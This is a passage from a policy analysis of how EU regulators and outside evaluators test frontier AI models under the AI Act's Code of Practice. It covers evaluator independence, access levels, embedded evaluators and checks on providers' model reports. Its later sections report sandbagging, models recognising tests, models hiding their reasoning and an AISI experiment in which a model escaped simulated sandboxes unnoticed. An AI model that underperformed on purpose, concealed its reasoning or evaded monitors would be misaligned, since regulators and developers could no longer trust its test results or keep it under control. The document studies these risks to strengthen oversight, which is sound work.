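Any one of these is enough, and the list is only indicative. This flexibility suits cyber testing, where a skilled hacker may have no doctorate or publications. Someone who has spent three years protecting hospital networks could also qualify without ever having tested a model. The requirement to combine skills applies to the team as a whole, so that person could work with an engineer who knows how to bring out a model's full ability. The Code does not specify how many team members need a qualification.

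The provider must also give the team the resources it needs, including enough staff, computing power and engineering support. Where appropriate, the team should have the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), earlier test results and relevant training data. Testers can use the training data to check whether the model was trained on their questions.

### Independent external evaluators

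Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it internally. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security. If they need to see commercial secrets, they must agree to protect them.

The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and is free from the provider's control in reaching conclusions. The definition presumably allows some paid evaluators, because few organisations could afford to test models for free. A laboratory that earned 5% of its income from OpenAI would probably count as independent of it, and one that earned 80% probably would not, but the glossary sets no threshold.

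A provider can go without external evaluators if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if it cannot appoint any with adequate qualifications. In the second case, the provider must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

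A provider could abuse the second exception by offering poor terms or demanding an unusual combination of skills, then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. This would be much harder if the AI Office had its own view of which evaluators were qualified.

### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject. Applicants needed experience with high-quality evaluations of frontier AI models or a strong record in governance work. The call excluded the requirements for the Commission's own experts, which the AI Act covers separately.

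The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July. The Office published a report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* sets out criteria that closely follow the Code. Under these criteria, evaluators should have expertise in the field and the skills to assess systemic risk, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

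Participants were positive overall but raised concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in the written report. It says the report gives its current views, which may change as the field develops.

Financial independence is difficult to score because an evaluator might receive fees, free computing time or donations from a company's shareholders, and these are hard to compare on one scale. If points for expertise could make up for a lack of independence, a brilliant team that relied on one provider for most of its income might outscore a competent team with no ties to it. Separate minimum scores for expertise and independence would prevent this.

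Providers would still choose their own evaluators, since a score is not a licence, but the system would give the Office a consistent basis for objecting to a poor choice. If the Office also published the scores, a provider would struggle to claim that no qualified evaluator existed when several with high scores were available.

The Office already has a Network of Evaluators. Its members are people and organisations that agreed to join when they took part in workshops in December 2024 or April 2025, so membership does not indicate quality. At the second workshop, participants reviewed one another's evaluations. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission planned to use the results in a legal act on how to evaluate models.

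### A small pool of testers

External testers include companies such as Irregular and Gray Swan, non-profits such as METR, and government bodies such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some testers work on several evaluations or with more than one developer. SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test and two of Anthropic's long virology tasks, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists it among the company's evaluators. METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

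This overlap can compromise independence even when no money is involved. If an organisation helps design a provider's internal tests and later acts as its external evaluator, it may miss faults in its own work. A provider could reduce this problem by having a different organisation check the tests or having the evaluator use new ones.

Government institutes do not depend on fees from the companies they test, but they still need the companies' cooperation, since AISI, for example, has no regulation to enforce. Their staff may also have worked for those companies. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised AISI for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using headhunters and salaries that are unusually high for government. People who helped build frontier models know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in their former employer or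 have friends there. An institute can deal with this by asking staff to disclose such interests and keeping them off certain tests. These rules are harder to apply when the pool of experts is small.

Vetting further reduces the pool of qualified testers. The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the parameters of an unreleased model, and a provider can apply the same checks to external evaluators. Testers who assess nuclear weapons risks may also need a security clearance, which only a government can grant. They may be independent of the provider, but they are likely to depend on that government for their work and for permission to discuss it.

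Making good practice easier to learn could widen the pool of qualified testers. AISI describes shared guidance from government institutes that includes advice for third-party evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full ability and make results comparable. This could help a competent security company start testing models, but it cannot replace years of experience in virology or industrial control systems.

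### How much of the model testers can see

A qualified tester can still reach the wrong conclusion if the provider allows too little access. Appendix 3.4 requires adequate access for internal teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to external evaluators. This access includes a helpful-only version of the model, if one exists. Where appropriate, it also includes reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. These traces can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or despite having it.

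The most detailed attempt to define levels of access comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider access to the model, information about it and the time available for testing. For access to the model, they distinguish three levels:

- With **black-box access**, testers can send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning traces. The model may be a helpful-only version.
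- With **grey-box access**, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- With **white-box access**, they can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it.

Internal data can make a test more precise. When a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the answer alone does not show whether the model gave that option a probability of 51% or 99%. A tester who can see the probabilities learns more from each question and needs fewer repeats.

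Charnock and colleagues combine these levels with the amount of information that testers receive:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Very large advances, or release decisions that depend on the test results |

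The researchers link the access levels to the three things "appropriate" can mean under the Code. They match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to methods that go further. Since the Code requires evaluations to be at least state-of-the-art, a new frontier model should normally get AL2 under their scheme. The AI Office need not accept this interpretation, and the researchers expect the standards to change over time.

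The right level of access also depends on the attacker in the risk scenario. Black-box access to a helpful-only version with suitable tools may be enough to imitate the five fraudsters in the hospital scenario. Testers need white-box access to imitate attackers who can retrain the model, such as an intelligence service with a stolen copy or anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Providers have reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could leak trade secrets, work out a model's size from the probabilities it returns, or use a helpful-only version to prepare a real attack. An evaluator that works for several companies might also unintentionally pass information about one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

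The researchers think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and secure rooms for reading documents. A provider can also let testers study some of a model's internal data through an interface without handing over its parameters. These precautions are a sensible way to guard against dishonest or careless people. After the incidents of summer 2026, providers also have reason to check an evaluator's test environment.

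Under the Code, a provider may not store or analyse external evaluators' questions to the model or its answers without their permission. Otherwise, the provider could learn the questions and train its next model to do well on them. But Anthropic's rules for cyber tests, written after the incidents, call for live monitoring, and the provider may have the best tools for it. The evaluator could do the monitoring itself, or let the provider monitor for safety but forbid it to use the data for training.

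### How much time they need

For most risks and methods, the Code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing or adapting a test, fixing faults in it, running it and analysing the results. Evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine the people who control them, each had under a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

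Short deadlines particularly limit how many times testers can repeat long cyber tests. GPT-6 Astra's median time to complete Zero Energy was 42.6 hours. A tester with one copy of the range could complete three runs of that length in a week of round-the-clock testing. If all three failed, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same calculation as for the hospital break-in. Four weeks would allow 15 runs, and if all of them failed, the limit would fall to 18%. Using several copies of the range at once would allow more runs in either period, if the provider paid for enough computing power.

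Twenty business days is too short for some of the most informative tests. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and AISI spent five months building Zero Energy before any model could attempt it. Evaluators therefore have to prepare tests like these before they receive the model. For a long trial with volunteers, they may have to use an earlier version of the model and then judge whether the results still apply to the new one.

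### Access after release and protection from retaliation

External testing continues after a model reaches the market, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may offer this access online, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, which can be stricter for access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

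Evaluators may fear that a company will close their accounts or sue them if they publish embarrassing results. Signatories promise not to take legal or technical action against them for their testing or publications, provided that the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data illegally, and handle any they come across responsibly;
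- do not intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

That procedure must not let the provider block or delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk. This exception could justify keeping a universal jailbreak for biological questions secret until the provider has fixed it, but it would be a weak justification for suppressing a finding that a model scored higher than the provider reported.

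The protection is a promise by companies that signed a voluntary code, so it does not bind other companies or prevent prosecution under computer-crime laws. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether it covers researchers who test the public version of a model without applying for the provider's programme, even if they are independent and follow all five conditions, because the measure mainly concerns evaluators to whom the provider has given access.

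### Evaluators inside the company

Even testers with generous access to a finished model cannot see how the company trained it, used it internally or decided to release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have prevented incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models may behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about timing is still convincing, because many of the worst incidents of the summer happened before the models involved were publicly available.

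Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees use company equipment and workspace and have access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, although it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

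The first results showed how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

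Outsiders therefore know that the published evidence is incomplete, which is much better than not being told about the omissions. They still cannot check METR's reasoning, although the AI Office could ask Anthropic for the missing evidence.

OpenAI began a more limited programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The programme also has rules on waiting periods for evaluators, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

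Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo are working at OpenAI to study whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

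These projects have limited relevance to CBRN weapons and cyber-attacks. An evaluator who finds that OpenAI's tests for deception are sound has not tested whether a novice could use the model to plan a biological attack. METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic does not count as an external evaluation of cyber risk. Both companies still need evaluators with expertise in each misuse risk. These evaluators could also work inside the companies, where they could check whether staff had tested the right version of a model and reported all bad results.

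OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. The programme may well satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a weaker commitment in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

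Other critics doubt that even full access would be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where the rules would exclude an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under review.

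Critics are right that METR lacks authority, and Anthropic's comparison with officials who work inside banks is misleading on this point. Bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to assess. Social ties may make evaluators reluctant to criticise, but METR did reveal the extent of Anthropic's redactions. In Europe, the Commission has the authority METR lacks, so embedded evaluators could give it evidence without needing powers of their own.

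It is also unclear whether embedded evaluators meet the Code's definition of independence. A team that works in the provider's offices, on its computers and with its permission relies on the provider in practice. Whether this counts as "operational dependence" may depend on the team's ability to continue its work and publish its conclusions after a disagreement with the provider.

The AI Office plans to discuss questions about embedded evaluators at an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks what extra qualifications these evaluators need, how long they should stay and when a provider may delay or redact their reports. It also asks which systemic risks they are best placed to assess, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a waiting period. The Office will select workshop participants based on written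 proposals. Martino Lena noted that Hungary has suggested going further and placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Providers would not pay these teams' salaries, but the EU would have to find enough qualified people to staff them.

### Should outside testing and accreditation be compulsory?

Article 55 requires providers to test their models but does not mention external evaluators. The requirement to use them comes from the Code, so a company that has not signed it could argue that tests by its own staff are sufficient.

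While experts were still drafting the Code, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that it should require outside assessment by default. Testers have wide discretion over their methods, so a company that tests its own models has many opportunities to favour a convenient result. At a workshop on the subject, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury similarly criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Soder and Oueslati add that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes, boilers and very large online platforms.

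They cite the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that companies should not assess themselves. But Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, who approved misleading accounts for years, so these cases support strict rules on independence more than outside assessment alone. The comparison with boilers is also imperfect because boiler inspectors can apply settled technical standards, while no harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. Evaluators therefore have to decide what to test as well as whether the model passes.

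Industry representatives opposed compulsory assessment during the drafting, and a common objection is that it would hold back innovation. Soder and Oueslati reply that Europe's best opportunity lies in using AI models throughout its economy. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot demand safety certificates from a technology giant, so independent tests would give it information it could not otherwise get. They also consider the cost of testing minor compared with the millions or billions that large providers spend on training. Their reply is strong on cost but weaker on time, because a four-week test can delay a release in a very competitive market. Giving evaluators earlier access would reduce the delay.

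The shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious objection. Soder and Oueslati proposed exempting providers that could not find a qualified evaluator in a four-week search, the same length as the 20-business-day call that the final Code gives as an example. They expect a firm requirement, with help from public grants and competitions, to encourage new organisations to enter the market, and they want governments to expand their own testing institutes. But demand alone may not produce good evaluators quickly, because experts in virology or industrial control systems take years to train. It could also attract companies that offer quick and favourable assessments.

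Accreditation, in which an authority formally recognises an evaluator as competent, is meant to prevent that. Soder and Oueslati want the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme with standards for competence, independence and integrity. Providers might then be more willing to share secrets with evaluators, and the Office would not have to investigate an evaluator afresh each time a provider appointed it.

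A badly designed accreditation scheme could make the shortage worse. One that relied heavily on publications would favour established organisations over specialists whose best work is confidential or classified. In its call for the January workshop, the AI Office asks how to take non-public work into account. Accreditation could also become outdated, because a team that was excellent at capture-the-flag puzzles in 2025 might not know how to test an agent that can take over a network. Accrediting evaluators separately for each risk, and for a limited period, would address this but create more work for the Office.

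Support for mandatory testing of frontier AI has grown since the Code appeared. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for such testing and a possible international oversight body. Their statement does not change the AI Act.

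## Checking the results a provider reports

The AI Office has to judge many tests it did not run. Its main source is the Model Report, in which a provider sets out its risk assessment and test results. Because providers report on their own products, the Office needs ways to find mistakes, omissions and overly optimistic conclusions.

### What a Model Report contains

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the European Commission's Code list the contents of a provider's report. The provider describes the model, the versions it plans to release and how it wants the model to behave, and includes the system prompt. It also explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it used and how it reached its decision.

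It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. In the hospital example, a provider that relies on its filters might name the discovery of a universal jailbreak. If somebody then finds one, the provider can't easily argue that its justification still holds.

Most of the provider's report is evidence. The provider must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each test, it explains what the tasks were, how it scored them, how it elicited the model's capabilities and how the scores compare with human scores, where these exist. It also describes the access and resources testers had. External evaluators can send their part of this information directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder for a provider to exaggerate how much access it gave them.

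Providers attach any available reports by external evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. A provider that used no external evaluator must justify this. The last part covers changes that could affect risk management more widely, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

### Deadlines, redactions and records

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, so the Office may first see the evidence on launch day. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for accepting the risk and describe any wider changes, but it need not include the test results. Customers could therefore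 be using a model for up to three weeks while the Office has the provider's conclusion without most of the evidence.

A provider must update the report when something materially undermines its case, such as a near miss or a much better testing method. If the provider changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They must give the Office each update within five business days of approving it.

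The Office receives these reports without redactions, except where national security laws that bind the provider require them. Providers may not redact reports to protect commercial secrets, since EU law already requires the Office to protect confidential information. The national security exception matters most for classified nuclear tests.

The public gets less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. Some companies publish much more. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which it wrote under its voluntary policy, has 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing mistakes it could have kept quiet, but only on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

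Providers must keep descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. The evaluation descriptions must be detailed and include the results, but the ten-year rule does not explicitly require providers to keep the original transcripts. Providers should keep these too. Anthropic could find its January incident in August because it still had transcripts to search.

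### Five random samples

For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In a test of an agent, one sample could be the complete record of a run. The AI Office can use these samples to check whether the provider's scores match what the model did.

Suppose a provider reports that its model broke into the practice hospital in 25% of a large number of runs, which is below the 30% at which it has promised to introduce safeguards. However, a faulty grading program recorded another 10% of runs as failures even though the model got in. The true success rate is 35%, so the safeguards should already be in place.

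The chance that all five samples come from correctly graded runs is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one comes from a wrongly graded run. With fifty samples, this chance rises to more than 99%.

| Share of runs wrongly graded | At least one in 5 samples | At least one in 50 samples | At least one in 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
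| 5% | 23% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 95% |

Five correct samples are weak evidence that the grading is sound, because at 95% confidence the error rate *p* could still be as high as 45%, the solution of (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.05. The Office would need 29 correct samples to bring that limit below 10%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If 10% of runs are wrongly graded, a reviewer who recognises only half of the errors has a 23% chance of finding an error among five samples.

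The Code allows the Office to ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. It would be sensible for the Office to do so routinely for any test on which the release decision depends, and to use the first five samples to learn how the test works.

Random samples are also unlikely to include rare events. Anthropic's first search of its cyber tests found six harmful runs among 141,006. Five runs chosen at random from that total would include one of the six about once in 4,700 attempts. The Code addresses this by requiring providers to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but a provider can do this only if it has noticed the run.

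Other problems would not show up in any number of samples. A provider could draw the samples unfairly, although the Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of runs and choosing the numbers itself. If the testers gave the model poor tools, the score would be too low even if every run were graded correctly. Samples also don't show whether safeguards were working outside the test. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

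Samples from the reported tests also do not reveal tests that the provider ran but did not report. Employees may be the only people who know about these tests. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against staff who inform the authorities about systemic risks. The Code's chairs asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for such reports.

### Reading transcripts and repeating tests

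A full transcript can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused, ran out of time or used a tool that did not work. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, and even if much of that was repeated text, no official could read five such runs in full. Reviewers need software, usually another AI model, to pick out the important passages, and they then have to check how often it misses something.

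Repeating a test is a stronger check on the score. An exact repeat can expose a calculation error or an invented result, but it will also reproduce any weakness in the test's design.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model had to choose one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio later gave both models the test in its usual, harder format, which requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement, and repeating OpenAI's test exactly would have hidden it again.

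Outsiders often cannot repeat the most important tests. They need access to the helpful-only version of the model, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time they are ready. Some tests, such as the eight-week laboratory trial, are also too slow to repeat for every release.

The AI Office can also compare a provider's results with those of external evaluators, if the two are independent. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR (2026) of its assessment of how well the model could do AI research. METR had ten business days of access and ran a few tests, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. When an evaluator relies mostly on the provider's figures, its agreement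 with the provider does not independently confirm them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside reader can find. They cover automated AI research and models acting against their developers' wishes, not CBRN or cyber misuse, but the same methods would work for a Model Report.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticised the survey's size, wording and limited choice of answers. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. A regulator could easily overlook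 inadequate evidence when the conclusion drawn from it is correct.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the same part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

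The public and private versions of the August report also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic publicly said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

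The public statement was arguably accurate, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or that Anthropic thought it might be higher. The AI Office should therefore compare the Model Report with what the company publishes. If a summary leaves out uncertainty that a decision depends on, the Office can ask why.

METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. One analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on an assumption about task difficulty. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways. The Office should expect similar disagreements even when it has seen all the evidence.

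*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter review of the August report's section on misaligned models, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything. This kind of review can find gaps in an argument but can't establish whether the underlying data are correct.

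### How complete published reports are

Reviewers can do little with a report that doesn't explain how a test worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), short for a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with experts from government, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, covering the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they brought out the model's ability, the results, how the model compared with people, and the conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives because a test graded by experts needs different details from one graded by a program.

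Reed and colleagues used the checklist to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two researchers worked separately, and the whole team then settled any disagreements. After that, the team invited the companies to comment.

| Report | Evaluation | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
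| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported evaluations | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. The companies could therefore improve by copying one another. No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have disproved the company's conclusion.

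Some omissions changed how dangerous a model appeared. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

These grades measure reporting, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor test. The study also left out red-teaming and uplift trials, and the companies wrote their reports before *STREAM* existed. But the three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report would probably have scored lower.

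A comparison by the Future of Life Institute supports this. The institute checked what eight companies had published about elicitation against the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. OpenAI said which kinds of test it had used tools and repeated attempts in, but not where it had used other methods, such as custom training and prompting. The institute found nothing about elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Those companies may have done the work without publishing it, and a signatory still has to describe it to the AI Office.

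Even a complete report contains choices that look more technical than they are. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in its capability tests. Under this rule, a model that completes 40 of 100 tasks and refuses ten scores 50%. This cautious choice avoids mistaking a refusal for inability, but it makes the score hard to compare with one from a company that counts refusals as failures. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such choices arise, so that every provider has to explain them in the same place.

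### How far standardised protocols exist

Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols", but providers have no official European protocol for testing whether a model could help with a biological or cyber-attack. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards bodies, are developing AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The standards the Commission has requested from them cover high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

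International standards also leave much of this gap open. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate shows that a company has certain procedures, not that its model is safe. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing in general and includes work on red-teaming. A provider could use it to organise and document tests, but would still have to find suitable virology questions or build a cyber range. Under the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the Code's requirements.

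In practice, the closest thing to a standard protocol is a widely used benchmark with a recommended method, and even this does not guarantee comparable results. All three reports that Reed and colleagues graded included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but they differed in the questions, the answer format and the details they published.

An official standard that fixed the tasks would soon be out of date, since leading models can go from failing a cyber test to passing it every time within a few months. It would be more useful to standardise the method, including how to count refusals, how many runs to report, how to calculate uncertainty and how to choose samples. Testers could then replace the tasks and still compare the results.

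### Models that recognise a test

All these checks become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". The Code's definition of deception covers cases where a model detects an evaluation and underperforms.

Sandbagging would make a dangerous model look weak in a capability evaluation. In a test of safeguards, if the model refuses more often because it suspects it is being tested, its safeguards would look stronger than they are in ordinary use. Repeating exactly the same test would not reveal either problem, because the model could recognise it again.

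Testers have relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, where it may mention that it suspects a test or is holding back. This evidence is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that several of the properties that let people oversee models were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

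One AISI experiment measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this much without visible reasoning could also, in principle, deliberately fail a question without leaving any trace in its text.

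Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, and its results do not show that any model has hidden a dangerous skill in an official test.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain them, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 adds that models sometimes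 changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged as limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed and that evaluation awareness might be more common. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, as Martino Lena notes. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, but said it would not accept any further loss of its ability to monitor the reasoning.

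Evaluators have several partial remedies. They can make tests more like ordinary work and vary the test setting to see whether the results change. They can retrain a copy of the model to do its best on the task, which is one reason the Code lists retraining as an elicitation method. They can compare scores across many tests, because a model that is excellent at general biology but unexpectedly poor at questions about dangerous viruses deserves a closer look. Evaluators with enough access can also look for signs of concealment in the model's internal data.

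AISI explains that a typical monitor reviews an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Providers therefore have a reason to keep that reasoning informative when they train new models, and a duty to tell the regulator if they cannot. For example, the Code says a Model Report should disclose when a model's reasoning is less legible to people, because this affects how far the AI Office can trust the other results.

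## How the Commission can test models itself

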